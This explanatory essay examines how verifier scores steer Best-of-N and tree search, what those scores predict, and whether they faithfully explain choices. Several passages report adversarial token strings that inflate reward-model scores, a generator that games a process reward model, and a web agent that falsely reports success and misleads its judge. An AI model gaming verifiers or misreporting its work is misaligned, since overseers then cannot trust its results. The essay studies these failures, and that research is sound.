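This calculation assumes exactly ten steps, one survivor per step, and no repeated candidates or tied scores. If candidates repeat or scores tie, the total is again an upper bound, which Beirami and colleagues proved for this kind of blockwise selection. The bound is likely to be looser here than for whole answers, because a generator repeats a short step more often than a long solution. A step with only two equally likely versions can add at most 0.69 nats, however often the generator samples it. Ten choices among steps and one choice among 460,000 solutions could also favour quite different answers, even if their divergence is equal.

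### Replacing the score

A more direct test keeps the generator and the selection rule and changes only the score. There are several useful replacements:

- **Random numbers.** The system draws a new number for each candidate. The numbers still determine which candidate it returns, but over many problems the results match those of a single sample, and the divergence is zero.
- **The reversed score.** The system returns the candidate that the verifier ranked last. If the verifier's ranking is informative, this should do worse than random numbers.
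- **An oracle.** The system scores candidates by their true reward, so it returns a correct answer whenever there is one. Its accuracy equals the generator's coverage.

The verifier's contribution to accuracy can then be expressed as a share of the distance between random choice and the oracle:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with verifier} - \text{accuracy with random choice}}{\text{accuracy with oracle} - \text{accuracy with random choice}}$$

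This test needs more than one problem. In the earlier example with candidates A to D, the verifier's score selects A and the reversed score selects D. Both answers are wrong, but a random choice would be right half the time.

Testing a replacement for the score in a beam search requires running the generator again. *Value Probes* (2026) does this for red teaming, in which an auditor model tries to provoke bad behaviour from a target model. The search keeps a few conversations after each turn, and in one condition it chooses which ones to keep at random. Comparing this condition with the scored searches measures the effect of the ranking, and comparing it with Petri, an auditing tool that follows one conversation at a time, measures the effect of the search structure. Petri gets the same token budget as the beam search, which makes many more calls per turn. The random condition still benefits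 from the auditor's skill, because the auditor proposes all the candidates.

*Learning to Search for Executable Patternmaking from Certified Programs* (2026) also keeps the search the same and swaps the ranking signals, one of which is a random order averaged over three seeds. Compilations done for ranking count against the search budget. One ranker has to compile every candidate before ordering them, while the random order compiles only the candidates it selects, so the ranker's score has to be informative enough to make up for the extra compilations.

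Researchers can also replace one informative score with another. *L2G-SR* (2026) searches for formulas that fit a dataset, using a verifier that predicts how far a candidate's structure is from the true formula. When the researchers replaced this prediction with the candidate's error on validation data in tests on physics problems, the final formulas fitted the test data less well and were further from the true structure. This shows that the verifier provided information that validation error did not, but without a random condition it doesn't show how much of the total improvement came from the verifier.

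### Varying the verifier's accuracy

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) gradually varied the quality of the score. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from Bird, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K maths problems. A simulated verifier computed a true score *s* between 0 and 1 from the correct result. It returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise.

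If *s* can only be 0 or 1, this one setting covers all three replacements. The verifier is an oracle at τ = 1, carries no information at τ = 0.5 and is fully reversed at τ = 0. Suppose that one of five candidates is correct and the system breaks ties at random. The chance of selecting the correct candidate is then:

| τ | Chance of selecting the correct candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
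| 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

A verifier that judges each candidate correctly 90% of the time still picks a wrong answer on a quarter of these problems, because it might mistakenly give any of the four wrong candidates a high score.

Chen and colleagues compared Best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, with tree search and with iterative correction, in which the generator revises its best program for up to ten rounds. The accuracy of Best-of-N rose linearly with τ. On the database tasks, all three methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation, a single answer with no verifier. Tree search did worse than the other two methods at 0.8 and below, then improved sharply at 0.9. With a perfect score, the results were:

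| Benchmark | Greedy answer | Best-of-N | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 16.0% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% (100 problems) |

The researchers concluded that tree search and iterative correction need a verifier with at least 90% accuracy to improve clearly on Best-of-N. None of the language models they tried as verifiers produced a statistically significant improvement. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

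The choice of verifier still mattered a great deal for Best-of-N. With the same generator throughout, using CodeLlama-13B as the verifier on Spider gave 57.5%, worse than the greedy answer. Rejecting queries that failed to run, and showing the verifier the results of the others, raised this to 65.5%. Fine-tuning the verifier as well raised it to 70.3%, close to the oracle's 71.0%.

A bad score can also lower accuracy more than random errors would. On GSM8K, when asked for a corrected program, the generator often wrote an explanation in plain English instead. The explanations shared words with the problem, and CodeLlama-13B scored them highly even though they could not run. Accuracy fell to 10.2% with iterative correction, compared with 39.4% with greedy decoding. The simulated verifier makes its errors independently, so it cannot reproduce a mistake that recurs whenever the generator writes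 a certain kind of text.

Chen and colleagues also examined 28 cases in which Best-of-N succeeded and tree search failed, using their strongest real verifier on Spider. In 17 of them, the verifier scored a wrong program higher than a correct one. In the other 11, the search ended without finding a correct program. Rescoring the finished programs could not have fixed those 11, although better scores earlier in the search might have.

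The 90% figure comes from one generator, five samples at a time and two kinds of task, so it is not a general threshold. Later work supports the broader point that the verifier's quality matters. *T1* (2025) proves, for a generator with two equally likely outputs, that a less noisy verifier makes Best-of-N more likely to return the correct one. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) uses the same generator-and-verifier framework for database queries. It reports that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was a better verifier than models with 13 billion, so a verifier's size is a poor guide to how much it can help.

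Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey reports gains of 10–40% from MCTS over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where systems can check final answers reliably. These gains are compatible with Chen's results, which use a different comparison. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, so part of the gain may come from having more candidates, which Best-of-N would also provide.

### A frozen generator and a separate verifier

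*Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) separates proposing solutions from choosing among them. Its method, ARTS, trains only the verifier and leaves the generator unchanged, because reinforcement learning can reduce the generator's coverage, and a verifier cannot select a solution that the generator has stopped writing. Over 300 steps of training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the probability of common correct solutions rose to about 1.6 times its starting value, while the probability of rare correct solutions fell to about 0.3 times.

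The ARTS verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learns from branching solutions. A correct final answer has a value of 10 and a wrong one 0.1. The verifier learns to score each partial solution as the sum of the values of its observed continuations. Despite the method's name, the experiments use Best-of-N and score only finished solutions.

The generator, Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote 16 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. These results are enough to calculate the gap described above, because choosing at random from the 16 has the same expected accuracy as a single sample.

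| How the system chooses among 16 solutions | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.7% | 0% |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 67.4% | 31% |
| Process reward model | 73.8% | 52% |
| ARTS | 74.6% | 55% |
| Oracle | 88.6% | 100% |

ARTS almost matched a version of the generator fully trained with GRPO, which solved 74.7% of problems with one answer each. It still left about 45% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. Hong and colleagues describe ARTS as "a selector, not a creator", since it could not solve the 11.4% of problems for which none of the 16 solutions was correct.

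The evidence that ARTS is better than an ordinary PRM is weaker. Its lead of 0.8 points amounts to four problems, and the PRM was ahead with eight samples. The scoring rules also differed, with the PRM using the minimum step score and ARTS the final value. The paper also lists 73.9% for the base model with 16 samples, and describes this result both as random sampling and as an oracle's upper bound. It can't be either, because random choice would give 57.7% and the oracle 88.6%. If it came from a majority vote, the ARTS verifier would have added less than one point to what the system could achieve without a verifier.

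On the problems that the GRPO-trained model failed in all 16 attempts, choosing at random from the frozen generator's solutions was correct 2.7% of the time. The two standard verifiers, a PRM and a pairwise reward model, were each correct 1.7% of the time, and ARTS was correct 6.9% of the time. So the standard verifiers chose which solution the system returned, but did slightly worse than chance. The subset may be very small, though, since these percentages would fit 58 problems, with each standard verifier solving one and ARTS solving four.

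### When the score decides nothing, or nearly everything

When 16 candidates all give the same final answer, the score cannot affect that answer. The KL formula can still give 1.84 nats because it treats each wording as a separate output, but the divergence measured over final answers is zero.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) describes how the benefit of selection shrinks as candidates become more alike. It assumes that the true reward of the candidates and the verifier's errors both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_V$. For a fixed number of candidates, the expected gain in true reward is then proportional to

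$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2}}$$

When both standard deviations are 1, this factor is 0.71. Halving the spread of the candidates reduces it to 0.22, and it is zero if they are all equally good, however accurate the verifier is. The number of candidates therefore matters less than how much they differ in quality. For example, in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' desktop experiments, the ten runs included both successes and failures on only 159 of the 361 tasks, so the judge could affect success on at most 44% of the tasks.

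A score also has no effect on the choice when every candidate gets the same one. Using a perfect oracle on Bird, Chen and colleagues found 25 questions that iterative correction answered correctly and tree search did not. In 12 of them, tree search failed to choose the right partial query from several with equal scores. Early in a search, before it has found a correct query, even the oracle may give every option a zero.

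At the opposite extreme, the candidates are all the available actions, and the score decides almost everything. This is nearly the case for the phone agent V-Droid. If a screen offers 20 actions, always taking the top-scoring one gives a divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, from a uniform random choice. Best-of-64 produces slightly more, even though its 64 candidates may be very similar and a tiny sample of what the generator could write.

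## What is the score a prediction of?

Best-of-N uses a score of 0.9 the same way whatever it means. The meaning depends on the labels the verifier was trained on, so a 0.9 from one verifier can mean something quite different from a 0.9 from another.

### Training targets

Most verifiers learn from one of four kinds of label: human preferences between outputs, the correctness of final answers, human marks on each step, or sampled continuations. For the last kind, a language model continues a partial solution several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. This method labels steps without human annotators.

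If a verifier had learned its target perfectly, a score of 0.9 would mean the following:

| Training target | Meaning of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Human preference | Nothing on its own. If another answer to the same prompt scores 0.4, raters prefer this one 62% of the time |
| Correct final answer | Nine in ten solutions with this score are correct |
| Human step labels | Nine in ten steps with this score contain no error |
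| Share of continuations that succeed | A model that continues from here succeeds 90% of the time |
| Whether any of eight continuations succeeds | Eight attempts from here include a success 90% of the time |

The training loss connects the labels to the number. For final answers, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give a common choice, binary cross-entropy:

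$$L = -\sum_i \left[ z_i \log r(x_i, y_i) + (1 - z_i) \log\left(1 - r(x_i, y_i)\right) \right]$$

Here $r$ is the verifier's score, and $z_i$ is 1 if solution $y_i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the verifier gives ten solutions the same score, and nine of them are correct. The loss on those ten is lowest when that score is 0.9, which is why researchers read these scores as probabilities.

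The last two rows of the table correspond to what *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls soft and hard estimation. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If a model succeeds from a partial solution 25% of the time, the soft label averages 0.25, but the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 0.90. A verifier trained on hard labels may therefore give a score of 0.9 to a partial solution from which the model usually fails.

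Soft labels are noisy because they come from few samples. If the true success rate is 0.9, all eight continuations succeed 43% of the time, and the training data then record a 1. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object that PRMs usually learn to reproduce this ratio as if it were exact, and that their single score doesn't show how far to trust it. Their model, BetaPRM, gives a second number, κ, for the reliability of the score μ. The standard deviation of the estimate is

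$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

For a score of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.10 if κ, the reliability estimate, is 8 and 0.03 if κ is 99. Using both the score and κ to choose among 16 solutions was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than using an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. The two methods differed in both training loss and selection rule, so the result doesn't show how much the reliability estimate contributed.

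### Correct steps and promising steps

A step can be correct without being a good way to reach the answer. Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the generator proposes two ways to begin:

- **X** adds the numbers in order: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10.
- **Y** pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, and states that each of the 50 pairs adds up to 100.

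X is correct, but 96 additions remain. If the generator gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about a 38% chance of finishing without a mistake. Y is wrong, because each pair adds up to 101. But suppose the generator usually checks a pair before multiplying, so that 80% of its continuations correct the mistake. An accurate PRM and an accurate value model would then disagree:

| Beginning | PRM: is the step correct? | Value model: will the solution succeed? |
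|---|---|---|
| X | Near 1 | 0.38 |
| Y | Near 0 | 0.80 |

A search that keeps only one beginning would keep X if the PRM scored them and Y if the value model did. Y is more likely to lead to 5,050, but X is better for a user who needs every line of the working to be right.

In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), a generator trained against a PRM ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which is an extreme case of a correct but unpromising step.

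*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that researchers use the name "PRM" for both kinds of verifier. Its own target is step correctness, and it marks only the first error because "correct" may be ambiguous after that. For example, if Y continues with "50 × 100 = 5,000", the multiplication is right but the result is not the answer to the problem.

The same distinction matters when a verifier trained on final answers scores an unfinished solution. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes such verifiers as too pessimistic about intermediate steps, since a later mistake can hide that the earlier steps were correct. That is a fault if the score is supposed to measure whether a step is correct, but a low score for a correct step may be accurate if the score is supposed to predict whether the final answer will be right.

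In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team trained PRMs on different kinds of step label and tested them in two ways. In one test, each PRM chose among eight solutions to a problem. In the other, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. This second test's F1 score combines the PRM's accuracy on wrong and correct solutions.

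| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The PRM trained on continuations was slightly the best at choosing solutions but by far the worst at finding errors. On the hardest set of problems, it located the first error in 12.1% of wrong solutions, compared with 29.8% for the PRM trained on human labels. A good Best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a score measures whether steps are correct. None of the three chose solutions better than a majority vote, which reached 66.2% without a verifier.

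A verifier can also learn to predict progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that adds a measure of improvement since the previous step to the estimated chance of success, so the combined score is no longer a probability. A step that raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.60 makes more progress than one that raises it from 0.85 to 0.90, although the second leaves the solution more likely to succeed.

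### Scores from human preferences

Reward models that learn from human preferences usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the same prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

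Training adjusts the scores $r$ to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. As in V-Droid's training loss, only the difference between two scores matters, so the preference data determine the scores only up to an added constant for each prompt. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, and two answers to another score 7 and 6. In both cases the model predicts that raters prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The higher numbers don't show that the second prompt received better answers. What the network learns across many prompts may make scores for different prompts roughly comparable, but this loss doesn't measure whether they are.

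Best-of-N avoids this problem because it compares answers to a single prompt. With a rule that accepts any answer scoring above 2, the constant can decide which prompts pass. A weighted vote can fail even within one prompt. In the example with candidates A to D, B and C share an answer and win the vote by 1.48 to 0.91, assuming that A and D give different answers. Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but A then has −0.09 and B and C together have −0.52, so A's wrong answer wins.

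The score also predicts only what raters prefer, and features unrelated to quality can predict that quite well. *RRM* (2024) points out that if raters prefer the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

### What verifiers respond to

A verifier may not have learned its intended target, and one way to find out is to edit its input. Tiwari and colleagues did this with worked solutions to maths problems and two PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, and Qwen's locates the first error. A good verifier should ignore a change of wording but lower its score when the solution no longer fits the problem. The average changes in score were:

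| Edit | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret because the paper's main text and summary statistics conflict. According to the text, Qwen's PRM mostly kept its scores high, while Skywork's scores most often fell by about 0.8. The averages, however, show a larger fall for Qwen's PRM than for Skywork's. Either way, at least one of the PRMs often gave a high score to a solution to the wrong problem.

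Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. Qwen's scores fell sharply when the numbers were changed, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong for at least one of the two PRMs. Skywork's scores changed little when false assumptions were inserted, but that may have a different explanation. In the paper's example, the inserted assumption is that two numbers are greater than 20. If the later steps ignore it, the final answer can still be correct, so a score that predicts success need not fall much. This explanation doesn't work when the question is replaced with an unrelated one, because the solution then fails under both targets.

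The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. With one 100-token string added, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM rose from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions not used in the search. These strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The attack hardly affected the scores from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and slightly lowered those from Qwen's.

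Xu and colleagues tested how editing a verifier's input changes which solution it selects. With a strong maths model generating the solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 64.4% for a single solution and 66.5% when the verifier chose from 16. Hiding the question from the verifier lowered the 66.5% only to 66.1%. They conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent and complete, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume.

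The verifiers may still use the question when they see it. All the candidates answer the same problem, and many probably restate its main facts, so a verifier can largely judge them without seeing the question. Hiding the question also lowered accuracy more with a weaker generator, Llama 3.2 1B. With that generator, picking the answer the verifier scored highest out of eight gave 35.2% accuracy with the question and 32.2% without it, compared with 24.8% for a single answer. Showing the verifier an unrelated question lowered accuracy to 24.0%, which eliminated the benefit of selection. This was worse than showing no question, so the verifier was using the question it was given.

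### Judging an agent's run

An agent's score is usually a prediction of whether it completed the task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, but its precision was 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it marked as successful had failed.

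The benchmarks' own fixed rules made different mistakes. They had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successes. For example, when a task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the check accepted "Acadia National Park" on its own but rejected a full sentence that contained the name.

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 30% of runs succeed, a judge with the GPT-4o judge's precision and recall would wrongly pass about 15% of the failures. If it kept the same error rates for an agent that succeeds 53% of the time, its precision would rise to about 86%, even though the judge had not improved.

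Newer judges do better on phone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 labelled runs, 53% of them successful. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the judging method and the underlying model. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges may be close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

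Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures marked as successes. Marking failures as successes is the more dangerous error for Best-of-N over whole runs, because a single failed run with a high score can displace a successful one.

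A more specific question may be easier to judge. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised phone agents, has its judge assess a list of criteria for each task. The judge and human annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 97 of 100 runs. This is the benchmark's own check, with only one annotator per run, so it is weaker evidence than the two larger studies.

### Whose prediction is it?

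A separate verifier's score is its own estimate, which need not match any prediction by the generator. Some verifiers are trained on continuations written by another model, the completer. *SCAN* stresses that these verifiers estimate the completer's chance of success.

Beginning X, from the example above, has a 38% chance of success when the model continuing it gets 99% of additions right. The same text has a 91% chance with a model that gets 99.9% right. If the weaker model wrote the continuations for the training data and the stronger one is now the generator, a score that accurately matches its training target will badly underestimate X's chance of success.

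Measuring the generator's own expectation would require a signal from the generator, such as its stated confidence or a pattern in its activations. Kumaran and colleagues showed that an internal signal of this kind can influence whether a model answers, but their experiment didn't include an external verifier. The tests by Tiwari and Xu change what the verifier reads but don't measure the generator's confidence. None of these experiments shows how closely the verifier's score agrees with the generator's confidence.

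Measuring the agreement would require both signals for the same candidates, along with the correct answers. The measurement would also have to compare candidates within each problem, because Best-of-N uses the ranking of candidates for a single problem. Both signals will probably be high on easy problems and low on hard ones, so they could correlate strongly overall and still rank the candidates for any one problem differently.

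Agreement wouldn't prove that either signal is right, because the generator and verifier may make the same mistakes. The Qwen team's smaller PRMs started as copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the solutions they chose among. A judge can also adopt the generator's mistakes by reading its text. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful.

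Mendes and Ritter note that much earlier work on tree search prompts the same language model to propose actions and to score them. The score still comes from a separate request, in which the model reads the state, writes a rationale and then gives a number. That number is the model's answer to a question about the state, not the probability it gave to the action when proposing it or a direct reading of its activations at that moment.

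Their WebShop results offer a rough test of whether models have special insight into their own proposals. With GPT-3.5 Turbo included as a scorer, the success rates were:

| Generator | Scored by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Scored by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 40.8% |

Pairs in which the same model proposed and scored actions averaged 38.2%, and mixed pairs averaged 39.7%. There is no sign that models judge their own proposals especially well, though the difference is too small to show that self-scoring is harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when GPT-4o scored its actions than when it scored them itself.

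## Does choosing the action make the score a faithful metric?

An explanation written after a decision may have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A verifier's score avoids this problem because the selection rule uses it to make the choice. The best argument for calling the score faithful extends this point to the whole system. If a system can reach its answer only through certain visible steps, those steps should be a true record of how it got there.

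### Building a system around its visible steps

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a question-answering system on this principle. They call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of a valid argument in logic. Their system receives a question and a list of statements, and works in a loop:

1. *Selection.* A language model picks statements from the list by their labels, such as "sent 3". A program then fills in the text, which stops the model from inventing facts.
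2. *Inference.* A second model reads only the selected statements, without the question, and writes a conclusion. The system adds the conclusion to the list.
3. *Halting.* A third model decides whether the new conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the model picks the answer that matches the conclusion. If no conclusion is enough after a fixed number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown".

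A fourth model, the value function, guides a beam search over these chains of steps. It was trained on partial chains labeled "correct" or "incorrect". A correct step had to follow logically and lie on the shortest known proof. To make incorrect examples, the researchers replaced one supporting statement with a random one. During the search, a chain's score is the log probability the value function gives to the word "correct".

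Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately and never trained the whole system on the accuracy of its final answers. They tested it on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, and on a version of EntailmentBank's school science questions that mixes irrelevant statements into the list. For comparison, they attached the same halting model and search to a "proof only" model, which writes each step freely. The last column gives the share of science questions on which the system made up a fact.

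| System | Logic puzzles | Five-step puzzles | Science questions | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and inference | 78.3% | 38.4% | 55.9% | 0% |
| The same with search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Proof only | 79.9% | 44.6% | 60.3% | 23% |
| The same with search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 76.2% | 40% |

To check whether the system uses the statements it is given, the researchers also gave it a list from an unrelated problem. On an easier version of the science questions, its accuracy without search fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of a model that writes a proof and then an answer fell only from 64.6% to 30.0%, so that model could often answer without the relevant statements.

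These results support the argument from construction, but they don't show that the score made the reasoning faithful. The value function chose between chains in both searches. For the proof-only model, it raised accuracy on the science questions by 16 points, but the share with made-up facts also rose, from 23% to 40%. In the other system, restrictions on what each model could read and write kept the proofs tied to the given statements, which selection by a score did not do on its own.

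### The case for supervising the process

Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made a broader case for such designs in 2022. It distinguished process-based systems, in which people can understand and supervise the separate steps, from outcome-based systems, which developers train end to end on final results. Supervising the process lets people use AI for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where the outcome may not be known for decades, and it also leaves the system no outcome measure to game.

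Ought compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, without seeing many similar telescopes succeed. Ought's counterexample is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because MuZero's developers trained all its components together to maximise reward, that component need not represent the world in a way people can interpret.

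In a related claim, OpenAI argued in 2023 that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it encourages a model to follow a process that humans have approved. Its experiment on MATH problems measured only the accuracy of the chosen solutions, so it did not test whether the reasoning was more interpretable.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* objects that such proposals can mistake a hope for a plan. Developers can plan for a model to print its steps, but they can only hope that no other important process runs between the printouts. The essay mainly discusses Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, which would allow a model hours of hidden brainstorming before each visible step. It says that Ought's version may depend on limiting hidden processing, which would weaken the objection.

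Verifier-guided search only partly fits Ought's description of a process-based system. Ought gives the example of a business adviser that imitates human decisions and uses a black-box predictor to choose between options that look equally good, and places it between process and outcomes. Best-of-N with a learned verifier has much the same structure. People can follow the selection rule, but they cannot learn from it how the generator and the verifier, both neural networks, work.

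### What the record of a choice shows

The argument from construction shows that if a Best-of-N system logs its candidates, scores, selection rule and tie-breaking rule, an observer can replay the choice of A or change it by editing a score. A soft Best-of-N system would also need to save its random draw, and a beam search would need to save the candidates it dropped in each round.

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and they collect several tests that researchers use for faithfulness. Two of them apply well here. An explanation passes the first if it leads to the same decisions as the system. In the four-candidate example, the ranking A, B, C, D passes because anyone who knows the ranking and the selection rule can work out that the system returns A.

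Under the second test, two models that always make the same decisions should get the same explanation. Suppose another verifier's scores are always the squares of the first's. The two would choose the same candidate from every pool, but the second would give A a score of 0.83. An explanation that consists of the ranking passes this test, while one that includes the score of 0.91 fails. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption behind the test is valid, and there is reason to doubt it, because two models may reach the same decisions in different ways. In this case the test gives the right result, because Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

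It would therefore be wrong to say that "the agent chose A because it expected a 0.91 chance of success". The size of the number did not affect the choice, and the number came from the verifier, whose estimate need not match any expectation the generator has.

Under some selection rules, such as those with a threshold, the size of the score does affect which action is chosen. That doesn't show that the score is accurate or that it represents what the generator predicted.

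### A score can cause a choice and be false

Creswell and Shanahan's appendix includes some strikingly inaccurate scores. It lists the ten highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring proofs that the system with search produced on the logic puzzles. The five lowest scores correspond to probabilities below 1 in 20,000 that the proof is correct. Yet four of these five proofs match the reference proof exactly, so they meet both parts of the value function's definition of "correct".

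Three of the ten highest-scoring proofs contain a step that doesn't follow. One proof uses the rule that if something is green and needs the mouse, then the mouse eats the cow. It applies this rule because the dog is green and the bald eagle needs the mouse, but the same animal must meet both conditions. The value function gave this proof a probability of over 99.99%. All three proofs reach the right final answer, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the errors.

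These fifteen proofs show that a score can guide a search that improves accuracy and still be badly wrong about individual proofs. They come from the extremes, so they don't show how often the value function is wrong. Scores used in a search are more prone to such errors than scores that are only logged, because picking the highest score tends to favour candidates that the verifier overrates.

### Why these candidates?

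Even an accurate score would explain only part of the decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a 2020 follow-up by Jacovi and Goldberg, draws on research into how people explain things to each other. People who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", and the right explanation depends on Q. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea.

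In the four-candidate example, the selection rule chose A over B because A scored 0.03 higher. But if the generator never wrote a solution by another method, the scores can't explain why A was chosen over one. That depends on which candidates the generator produced before the verifier scored them.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how an earlier stage can make a decision that a later stage appears to make. They examine text classifiers with two parts, a selector that highlights some of a text's words and a predictor that receives only those words. The selector can determine a label first and then highlight words that will lead the predictor to it. The highlights are therefore not guaranteed to be faithful, although researchers had considered them faithful by construction because the predictor had no other input.

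In their fictional example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then highlights only "disappointed". The predictor does use the highlighted word, but a user who sees the highlight would misunderstand why the system classified the review as negative.

The highlights can also carry information that a reader would not notice. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a new classifier to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one of the models, the classifier was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't prove that the original predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented it.

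Similar problems could arise in verifier-guided search. If a generator's candidates nearly all agree, the generator has largely settled the answer before the verifier chooses. In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the selection model receives the question, so it might settle on an answer first and then pick statements that lead to it. Their test with unrelated statements shows that the system depends on its statements, but does not rule out this possibility.

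A designer could reply by recording the generator's probability for each candidate, but this would show only how likely the candidate was, not why. The design of the phone agent V-Droid is a better solution, because fixed rules list nearly every possible action on the screen, and an observer can read those rules to find out why an action was listed. Few tasks have such a short list of options, and an agent that writes essays or programs could not use this approach.

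### Can a written critique supply the reasons?

A score of 0.91 also doesn't show which features of A produced it. The verifier might have checked the algebra or responded to confident wording. A process reward model narrows this down by scoring each step, but each step's score is still a single number. Researchers can edit a solution and see how the score changes, as Tiwari and colleagues did, but then the experiment, rather than the score itself, provides the evidence about what the verifier responds to.

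Some verifiers, known as *generative reward models*, write a critique before giving a verdict. This seems to answer the objection, since a user can read the reasons. To assess this answer, it helps to check whether the reasons match those people give, whether they justify the verdict, and whether they affect it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that 19 language models gave for their verdicts with those of human experts. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, with a length limit of 100. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred the same set of advertisements as the experts. o3 criticized the other set for breaking the length limit and leaving out the app's name, and its critique matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini praised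 the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" in the preferred set, and its critique matched none of the experts' reasons.

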